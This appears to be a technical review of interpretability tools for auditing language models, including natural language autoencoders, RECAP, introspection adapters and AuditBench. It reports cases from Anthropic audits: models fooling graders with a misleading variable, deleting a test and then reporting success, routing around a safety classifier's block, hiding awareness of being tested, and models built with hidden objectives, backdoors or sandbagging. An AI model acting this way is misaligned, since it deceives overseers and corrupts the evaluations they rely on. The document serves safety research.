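A description's claims about the theme of a text are true more often than its claims about names, and invented details are usually related to the subject. For one passage about Korean historical records, the description correctly identified the topic but also said that the text mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that the passage doesn't name. An auditor who knows some Korean history might find this detail reassuring, even though it is the least reliable part of the description.

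The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. Checking for repetition therefore helps screen out one-off inventions, but not habitual guesses, such as "book" in the secret-word tests, which the reader will repeat.

The reconstructor could in principle help detect false claims, since a claim that doesn't fit the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. On individual texts, however, the results were too noisy to show which claims were true.

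These error rates are for claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about the model's plans or beliefs, the claims auditors would most like to rely on.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method, tested whether a description could be used to identify the activation it described among 1,000 candidates. According to Denamganaï, this succeeded 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took the result mostly as a sign that the training loop worked. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

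In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) turned this gap into a general objection. They imagine a description with two claims. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. Even if the second claim does affect the score, that is because it changes how close the reconstruction is, not because it is true. A high FVE therefore shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it is right about what the activation does.

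They interpret the deletion experiment the same way. False claims about the right topic help the reconstructor more than unrelated claims do, as one would expect if it rewards closeness to the subject. Every claim in that experiment was about the input text, so it tested no statements about the state's role.

Denamganaï tested the objection on the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned several candidate descriptions into vectors, and the test picked the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. This is a generous test, because a human auditor can't compare descriptions with the activation itself. The test picked the right description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were copies of the right description with one claim changed, it picked the right one 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7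 points; guessing would give 50%).

In one example, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Such edits, which made the description false but barely changed its wording, increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept the description true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting another conversation's description increased it by almost 24 degrees.

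The experiment probably makes the reconstructor look somewhat worse than it is. It assumes that the original descriptions are true, and we know that such descriptions contain many false claims. Where the original claim was already invented, replacing it with another invention gives the reconstructor no reason to prefer either. The test was also small, covering 35 conversations and one autoencoder. (A trained probe on the reconstructor's output was much better than the usual cosine score at telling original descriptions from reworded ones, so some useful information may be going to waste, but Denamganaï hadn't yet tried it on the false claims.)

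Dingeto approached the same question by asking how much each claim contributes to the score. The score here is a cosine similarity rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

$\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and the floor is the average similarity to mismatched activations. For example, with a floor of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.92, the score is 0.84. If changing one claim to a false alternative lowers the similarity to 0.90, the score drops by 0.04 to 0.80, so the claim counts as grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

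Another released Qwen autoencoder produced descriptions that scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at the 0.05 threshold and 4.2% at 0.02. The true share is likely higher, because when Dingeto added a topic known to be in the activation as a control, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at a similar rate, the 2.1% would still become only 7 or 8%.

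Part of the problem lies in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts from it about a third as well as the general gist. A verbalizer that has the gist but no details can either stay vague or invent them, and its warm start taught it to write as Claude does when Claude can see the whole text.

The strongest evidence may be an experiment, again as Denamganaï reports it, in which Zhang and Turner gave one autoencoder a warm start on deliberately implausible claims. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but a language-model judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%. So two autoencoders can reconstruct activations almost equally well even when one writes far less believable descriptions. In the standard version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. This is a worse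 result than on Claude, where the error rate stayed flat, although the model and the judging criteria were different.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could answer with their steering experiments. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description changed which numbers Opus 4.6 chose, so the word had some connection to the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld anticipate this reply. They accept that the edited word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, but a misleading word that led to the same region would have scored just as well, so only the steering tested the description. They add that the result does not show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

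The objection to the FVE score seems right to me only if FVE should be treated as a measure of truth, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat it as one.

 They advise auditors to treat descriptions as hypotheses and to confirm them by other means.

This advice can help with hidden goals or strategic deception when a claim predicts behaviour, though Šekrst and Geld doubt it because no independent record of the model's state exists in those cases. Their own proposal provides a test. An auditor edits the claim about the state's role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score does not support the claim. If it does, the auditor steers the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. A failed steering attempt proves little, since even the rabbit edit worked only about half the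 time.

### Better tests and a better recipe

Bazzani and Mossing responded in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) with tests closer to an auditor's work, all run on Qwen3-8B. Mossing works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the original paper.

They first tested for knowledge that the model has but can't report well when asked: a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or descriptions of a few activations from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every wording, which is better than the text-only baselines in the previous section would suggest. But the verbalizer's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to mention such attributes. A fairer baseline would be a copy of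 Qwen3-8B trained to write the same summaries from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

Another test checks whether the description reveals why the model got a multiple-choice question wrong. The prompt contains 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers rerun the last question without the mark to learn whether the mark caused the error, and a judge tries to tell from the description whether it did. Scores improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the changes to the method helped. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

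In the third test, Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented an answer without saying so. Some descriptions of these cases included phrases such as "mock license records", which indicated that the answer was invented. Only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts were wrongly judged to indicate an invented answer. Results varied too much between training runs to compare different autoencoders.

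Bazzani and Mossing then changed the method itself by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted mixture of activations from earlier tokens. In a final phase of 50 training steps, a language-model judge rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. This phase made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting concepts the researchers had injected into the target's activations.

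Applying the same supervision throughout training worked badly, because the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One source text announced an event by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago. The supervised one described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but gives an auditor less information.

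More training does not always make the descriptions more informative. All the scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and about how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction, measured by FVE, kept improving. Descriptions of secret words in the game Taboo improved for most of the 500 steps. Anyone who uses FVE to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with a worse tool for a particular audit.

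The same paper shows that a high FVE can mean little. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64. That is within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for their finished autoencoders, although the target models differ. An autoencoder that received 12 neighbouring activations reached about 0.8, but it had partly learned to copy the text. Its longest word-for-word quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

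To reduce computation, Bazzani and Mossing average the activations over a window of tokens and describe the average. With 64-token windows, a 10,000-token transcript needs about 160 descriptions instead of 10,000. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. Taboo words became harder to find as the window grew, because the clearest trace is at a single token, while invented facts became easier to find until the window was longer than the invented passage. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would need to try several window sizes.

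### Training the target to be readable

These improvements don't change the target, so they can't help when the activation doesn't contain the information. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement, apparently because the verbalizer had only restructured its sentences.

Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, changes the target model. During training, small linear predictors read its activations at a chosen layer and try to recover designated facts, such as whether certain words appeared recently. Their errors count towards the model's own loss:

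$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + w\,L_{\text{heads}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, $L_{\text{heads}}$ is the predictors' loss, and $w$ is the weight on the predictors' loss. The model learns to keep the designated facts where a linear probe can read them. Dingeto measured success with new probes trained afterwards, to make sure the model and the predictors hadn't merely adapted to each other.

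In the toy setting, new probes recovered the designated facts perfectly, new verbalizers stated them almost without error, and the private codes disappeared. Results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With up to 64 designated words, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. But only 44% to 46% of the words that a new verbalizer stated were true, up from 6% for the ordinary model.

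The model's loss rose slightly for a few facts and considerably for many. With 64 words, it rose by 0.010 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1% and isn't clearly different from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by about 13% to 18%.

With RECAP, an auditor can use a probe to check what the verbalizer writes. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that keeps the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for the false word. A probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but did no better than guessing on the ordinary model.

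The protection covers only what the developer designated in advance, and the RECAP model had no advantage for other words. The developer also has to keep the designated facts in the training objective, because they were lost within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning without the predictors. Changing the activations at the chosen layer hardly affected Pythia's behaviour, so the model may store the designated facts without using them.

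RECAP also can't be added to a model whose weights have to stay fixed. It helps an auditor of a deployed model only if the developer already trained the model with it and designated the facts the audit needs.

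## How Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit its models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners in April. Both audits took place before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method, so the system cards use different names for the reader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, calls it an "activation oracle", although it took no questions as input and wrote 256 tokens about each activation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls it an "activation verbalizer".

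### Russian answers to English messages

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to someone in distress who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

The descriptions mentioned Russian before the message reached "vodka", the word that looks like the obvious cause of the model's Russian reply. The message begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here". At "next", the description was already of a text that "opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia became active at the same token. At "sitting", the description was of broken English, "likely translated from Russian". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

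Text inversion is a poor explanation for these readings. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "next" depends only on the words up to that point, and "Mom is sleeping in the next" contains nothing to suggest Russian. A reader that tended to mention Russian regardless of the activation could still have produced these readings. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched the descriptions of five transcripts, in each of which the model had switched to a different language. In each transcript, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it, and they report that mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

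The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" language, which suggested that some fine-tuning examples might have paired an English translation of a prompt with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of a foreign speaker and answer in that speaker's language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

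This is the most convincing of Anthropic's diagnoses, because the reading led to a prediction about something outside the model that people could check. It doesn't quite prove that the faulty examples caused the switching, which would require retraining the model without them. It also supports using a reader that takes no questions, since, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, it is hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have led to the same observation.

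In another case, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, even though its working repeatedly arrived at 24. The team already suspected that the model had memorized problems with incorrect answers, and used the descriptions to help trace the behaviour to the model's training data.

### The tool that returned 492

An automated audit, in which a language model tests the audited model in many invented situations, showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported surprising results from its tools. In one example, a user asked it to run a simple calculation with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 told the user the result was 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user but also told it to report them accurately.

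SAE features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model meant to deceive. They then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The tool's output had activated a feature for numbers ending in 92, but the answer was influenced more by a feature for numbers ending in 91, which became active when the model worked out the answer while reading the question. Apparently, the model relied on its own earlier calculation and did not plan to mislead anyone.

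Just after "491", one description was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception at the misreported answer but not before it, and infer that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned it. As another check, they had the model continue the conversation in the user's place, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

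The timing is useful evidence, though a verbalizer can fail to mention a plan that exists. Its wording can also be imprecise. Another description called the answer "subtly wrong", but 491 was the correct result of the arithmetic, and the only error was reporting it as what the tool had returned.

Anthropic's two accounts of this case differ on which method came first. In the May 2026 paper, the descriptions suggest that the model computed the answer in advance, and the attribution graph then confirms it. In the February system card, that explanation comes from the graph, and the descriptions are then used to support the claim that the model recognized its report as false. The two methods agree in both accounts, but it's unclear whether the descriptions alone would have led anyone to the right explanation.

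### Signs that Mythos Preview was thinking about a grader

One training task required Mythos Preview to work without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of its script. Nothing in the script used the variable, and the model never mentioned grading.

Descriptions of the model's activations called the variable a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and included speculation about which file restrictions a grader would check. The natural hypothesis is that the model was trying to fool an automated grader.

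Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader affected what the model wrote, and the descriptions are the only internal evidence it presents for this case. The script supports the hypothesis, since an unused variable with that name has little purpose except to mislead a checker. But a reader that guessed from the script would reach the same conclusion, so the descriptions add less than they seem to. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the evidence when it says the descriptions "revealed" the model thinking about how to avoid detection.

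A second case has slightly more support. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

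An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules became active during the deletion, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They trust the descriptions anyway because so many tokens produced them, and suspect that their SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. They may be right, but the task's instructions stated that most of the reward came from passing the tests. The idea of grading could have come from that text, which would also explain why it appeared in the descriptions of many tokens. The best causal evidence for hidden reasoning about rewards is still the "reward to penalty" edit, which was done on a different model, Opus 4.6, with an artificial prompt.

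SAE features and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions sometimes gave different impressions of the same act. In one case, a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned a way around it by leaving a place for the user to add the flag at launch. SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active, but the autoencoder's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate, with phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call".

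Anthropic's interpretation is that the features tracked the fact that the model was circumventing a check, while the descriptions conveyed that the model didn't consider this wrong. That is possible, but the descriptions could also simply repeat the justification that the model was writing at the time. An auditor who had used only one of the tools would have come away with a much harsher or much kinder view of the model. (All these cases involve early versions of Mythos Preview, which may have behaved differently from the final one.)

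### Measuring awareness of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to have it shut down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. But descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

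Earlier evidence had suggested that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in February that the UK AI Security Institute had found the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of simulated interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked each model which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

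To measure this unspoken awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded each description for awareness of an evaluation. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader found it in at least one of the 50 descriptions.

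The grader was difficult to design because a description can mention a task's format without implying that the model recognizes a test. "Consistent with swebench task format" counts as recognition, since SWE-bench is a well-known coding benchmark, but a reference to methodically analysing code does not. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

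That sounds reassuring, but counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one description makes small errors add up. If each description independently has a probability $p$ of being flagged, the probability that a transcript with $n$ sampled tokens counts as aware is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $n = 50$, a false-positive rate of just 1% per description would flag about 40% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Agreement on 97% of 186 descriptions can't rule out a 1% error rate, so the results from real use are a more important check.

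Those results suggest that the grader doesn't flag transcripts indiscriminately, though it may make other errors. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. According to Anthropic, it flagged under 1% of ordinary claude.ai traffic from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

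The researchers used the Claude Code result as a rough noise floor and compared it with seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, where the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding.

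A rate just above 5% doesn't mean much on its own. A result of 2 out of 50 transcripts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The higher figures are more convincing, especially given the low rate on claude.ai.

### Three manipulations in place of a true answer

Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect its confidence that it was being tested, and looked at whether the measured rate moved in the expected direction.

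The comparison between evaluations and real use was one of these manipulations. In another, Anthropic had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which isomer it was. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

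A reader that only guessed from the text could pass both of these tests. Exam questions are recognizable from their wording, and a message from a chemist looks less like an exam question, regardless of how the target represents either text.

The remaining manipulation does more to rule this out. The researchers took the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matched prompt without that statement. They then ran the model on six evaluations while adding the resulting vector to its activations at every layer, or subtracting it. Adding the vector raised the measured rate on all six and subtracting it lowered the rate, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. The evaluation prompts stayed the same, so the change must have come from the model's altered state or from the responses it wrote in that state.

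However, the researchers added the vector at the same layer that the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may simply have detected the addition. In that case, the test shows that the verbalizer can report this direction when it is strong, but not that it correctly reads weaker, naturally occurring suspicion. Each of the three manipulations has another plausible explanation on its own, but together they make a reasonable case that the measurement tracks awareness of being tested.

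### Why the rate is only relative

On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. The measured rate is clearly an undercount, since the model must have represented that possibility somewhere to write it down.

Sampling explains part of this. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the suspicion took up only a small part of them. If 20 tokens in a 4,000-token response produced descriptions that mentioned the suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. But sampling doesn't explain all of it, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion often didn't mention it.

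The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. In the same example, sampling 10 tokens would give a rate of about 5%, and sampling 200 would give about 63%, with the same model in the same state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

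The choice of reader and grader can also affect the results. In the February system card, Anthropic applied an earlier grader to 50 random tokens from the same blackmail test and reported very high rates of unspoken awareness, including in many transcripts where the model mentioned nothing. The setups aren't directly comparable, which is a good reason not to compare figures across audits.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read activations at the colon that opens each assistant turn instead of sampling at random. The model often stores information about its coming response at that colon. The researchers first removed test scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In the remaining automated audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being evaluated, which the model mostly left unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 Claude Code transcripts, 7 of about 2,700 turns (roughly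 0.3%) showed such awareness.

The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness from pairs of prompts, one describing the situation as a test and one not. Its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic calls the probe somewhat noisy, but without a record of the model's beliefs, we can't tell which tool was wrong more often. The system card includes four examples that both tools flagged. In one, the model was acting as a credit union's assistant and offered crisis resources to a user who seemed suicidal. The agreement makes those four cases more credible but doesn't make the 7.6% figure any more certain.

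Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the verbalizer's descriptions to asking the model whether the preceding conversation was a test. When asked afterwards, the model can look back over the whole conversation and notice clues it missed while responding. It might also lie. They speculate that the verbalizer is less able to draw new inferences because it receives only one activation, but a single activation can contain enough information to identify a familiar benchmark.

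A model's unspoken awareness of being tested matters because it may improve the model's behaviour during tests. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour in the automated audits increased moderately, mainly because the models cooperated more with misuse. Rates of blackmail in Opus 4.6 stayed near zero. The increase could mean that the models are less careful when they think nobody is testing them. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes suspicious requests, both in testing and in real use.

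### Searching for a hidden objective in Haiku 3.5

In the cases above, nobody knew the right answer beforehand. Anthropic has also tested the method on a model organism with a hidden objective.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on fictional documents about them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal why. After this training, the model also exploited the other 5. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly give them high scores, so this is good evidence that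 the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams of human researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, and the team without access did not. The fastest success came from one researcher who used an SAE and took 90 minutes. An ordinary search of the training data with the same query found the revealing documents equally well, so this success doesn't show that the SAE extracted hidden knowledge from the model. The SAE was more useful when the starting point was a chocolate omelette recipe the model had written. Searching the data for the recipe found only other recipes, but the features active as the model wrote it included some for reward-model biases.

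*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with an AI agent and reports that it won the game 42% of the time. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, that agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the fictional documents but not with one trained on other data. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include in the SAE's training data.

The test of natural language autoencoders was therefore stricter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the autoencoder and a new SAE on generic text. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use the autoencoder, use the SAE or search the training data. It succeeded only if its final report established that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than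 just listing odd behaviours.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the response that mentioned "known reward model biases".

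The improvement is large, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of audits. At a success rate of 13%, ten independent audits would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone would then have to recognize it among about nine wrong ones. The 42% for the earlier agent isn't a fair comparison because that agent used a different model and software.

The autoencoder also raised the agent's success rate when the agent could search all the training data. But the agent did better still when it could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional documents. When it had all the data, it assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. When it had only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the autoencoder didn't help. An auditor who has the relevant data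 should search it before training an expensive reader.

The SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models are biased, presumably because that idea was too rare in generic text. The natural language autoencoder helped the agent connect a habit to its cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

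The grading rules and the choice of layer both favour the autoencoder. The researchers changed the rules from the earlier work to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. The change seems fair, but it benefits tools that produce such evidence in words. The researchers also trained the autoencoder at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to choose the earlier layer and could easily have missed the objective.

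### Whose knowledge was it?

The autoencoder's training text contained nothing about the fictional research. But the researchers had initialized the autoencoder from the audited model, as they would in a real audit, so the verbalizer started with everything that model had learned from the fictional documents. Its descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study, even when the prompt was generic, such as "What is your hidden goal?"

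The name could have come from the target's activation or from the verbalizer's own memory. The source hardly matters if the auditor only wants to learn what the model was taught, because the verbalizer inherited that knowledge from the audited weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as training that draws out the model's latent knowledge. The source matters a great deal more if the auditor makes the stronger claim that the target was thinking about reward models when it put chocolate in an omelette.

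Running the same verbalizer on activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was never trained on the fictional documents, would help show whether mentions of reward-model biases come from the activations or from the verbalizer. If the descriptions still mentioned those biases, the verbalizer would be the source. Li and colleagues' reversed test worked the same way.

The result is more encouraging than one might expect, given that Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned to leave out the secret of the model they were trained on. Thoughts about reward models probably appeared in few of the generic texts used here, so the verbalizer had less chance to learn to ignore them. Mentions of the objective generally increased as the autoencoder trained, but the researchers couldn't explain a large spike about halfway through.

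### From suggestion to diagnosis

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to add checks for unspoken evaluation awareness to future pre-release audits. So far, descriptions have been most useful for helping investigators decide where to look. Investigators confirmed the explanation of the Russian replies by finding the faulty training data, and that of the 491 case by using an attribution graph to trace where the number came from. The explanation of the macro flag is plausible but has no such confirmation. An outside auditor with only a verbalizer and recorded activations could not have confirmed any of the three explanations, because only Anthropic had the training data and the means to trace the model's computation.

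## Introspection adapters: making a fine-tuned model describe its own behaviour

Anthropic's investigators usually started from odd behaviour they had already noticed in Claude. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model often has no such clue. The auditor can ask the model what it learned from fine-tuning, but language models answer such questions unreliably. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA that makes models answer such questions better. The auditor attaches this introspection adapter to the fine-tuned model and asks whether it has any unusual habits.

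Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*. They trained a LoRA to make a fine-tuned model describe the effects of its fine-tuning. In one test, each variant of a model wrote like a fan of some topic, such as Star Wars, only when the prompt began with a trigger phrase. The LoRA had to make the variant name its topic. According to Shenoy and colleagues, the method didn't generalize to other kinds of behaviour. Their version uses larger models, more varied training examples and an extra training stage to reduce invented reports. They consider the larger models the most important change.

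### One adapter for hundreds of variants

The method requires models whose behaviour the researchers already know. Shenoy and colleagues made them by training many separate LoRAs on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each to implant a chosen behaviour. For most categories of behaviour, they got the training data by instructing a model to behave in the chosen way and keeping the responses in which it did.

| Category | Variants | Example |
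|---|---|---|
| Sandbaggers | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless distracting quirks |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
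| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

The researchers then trained a single further LoRA, $\tau$, to work with all the variants. With both LoRAs attached to variant $i$, a layer computes

$$h = Wx + \Delta_i x + \tau x$$

$W$ is the base model's weight matrix, $\Delta_i$ is the LoRA that implanted behaviour $i$, and $\tau$ is the introspection adapter. Training changes only $\tau$. Each example consists of a question $q$ about the model's behaviour and a true first-person answer $y$, such as an admission that it plays down fire risks, and the loss falls as that answer becomes more probable:

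$$L(\tau) = -\mathbb{E}_{(i,q,y)}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus \tau}(y \mid q)\big]$$

$M$ is the base model and $\oplus$ means attaching a LoRA. Since $\tau$ is the same for every variant, it can't simply store one answer. If two variants answer the same question differently, the difference must come from $\Delta_i$, apart from any randomness in choosing words.

An adapter trained this way still invents behaviours. To discourage that, Shenoy and colleagues kept 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage, let the adapter describe those variants, and had a language model score each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with descriptions that scored at least 2 points lower, and trained the adapter to prefer the better one. The technique is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and its standard loss for one pair is

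$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\tau(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_\tau(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the better description, $y^-$ is the worse one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the adapter as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69, because the adapter has not yet changed and the bracket is 0. If training raises the log-probability of the accurate description by 2 and lowers that of the invented one by 3, the bracket becomes 5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

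This stage improved the reports, but it doesn't teach the adapter to answer that there is nothing to report. Every variant has an implanted behaviour, and the scoring guide gives a bland answer such as "I try to be helpful" a 3 or 4, so a bland answer can only be the worse one in a pair. The missing training may explain why the adapter invents behaviours when the researchers attach it to the unmodified base model. Many of its reports on that model describe behaviours from the adapter's training set.

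### AuditBench

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from synthetic documents. The team also trained the two models in each pair not to confess the behaviour, using a different method for each.

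A language-model agent investigates each model by chatting with it and using whatever tool the researchers provide, then submits ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in an average of 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with an activation oracle, which Shenoy and colleagues identify as the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals.

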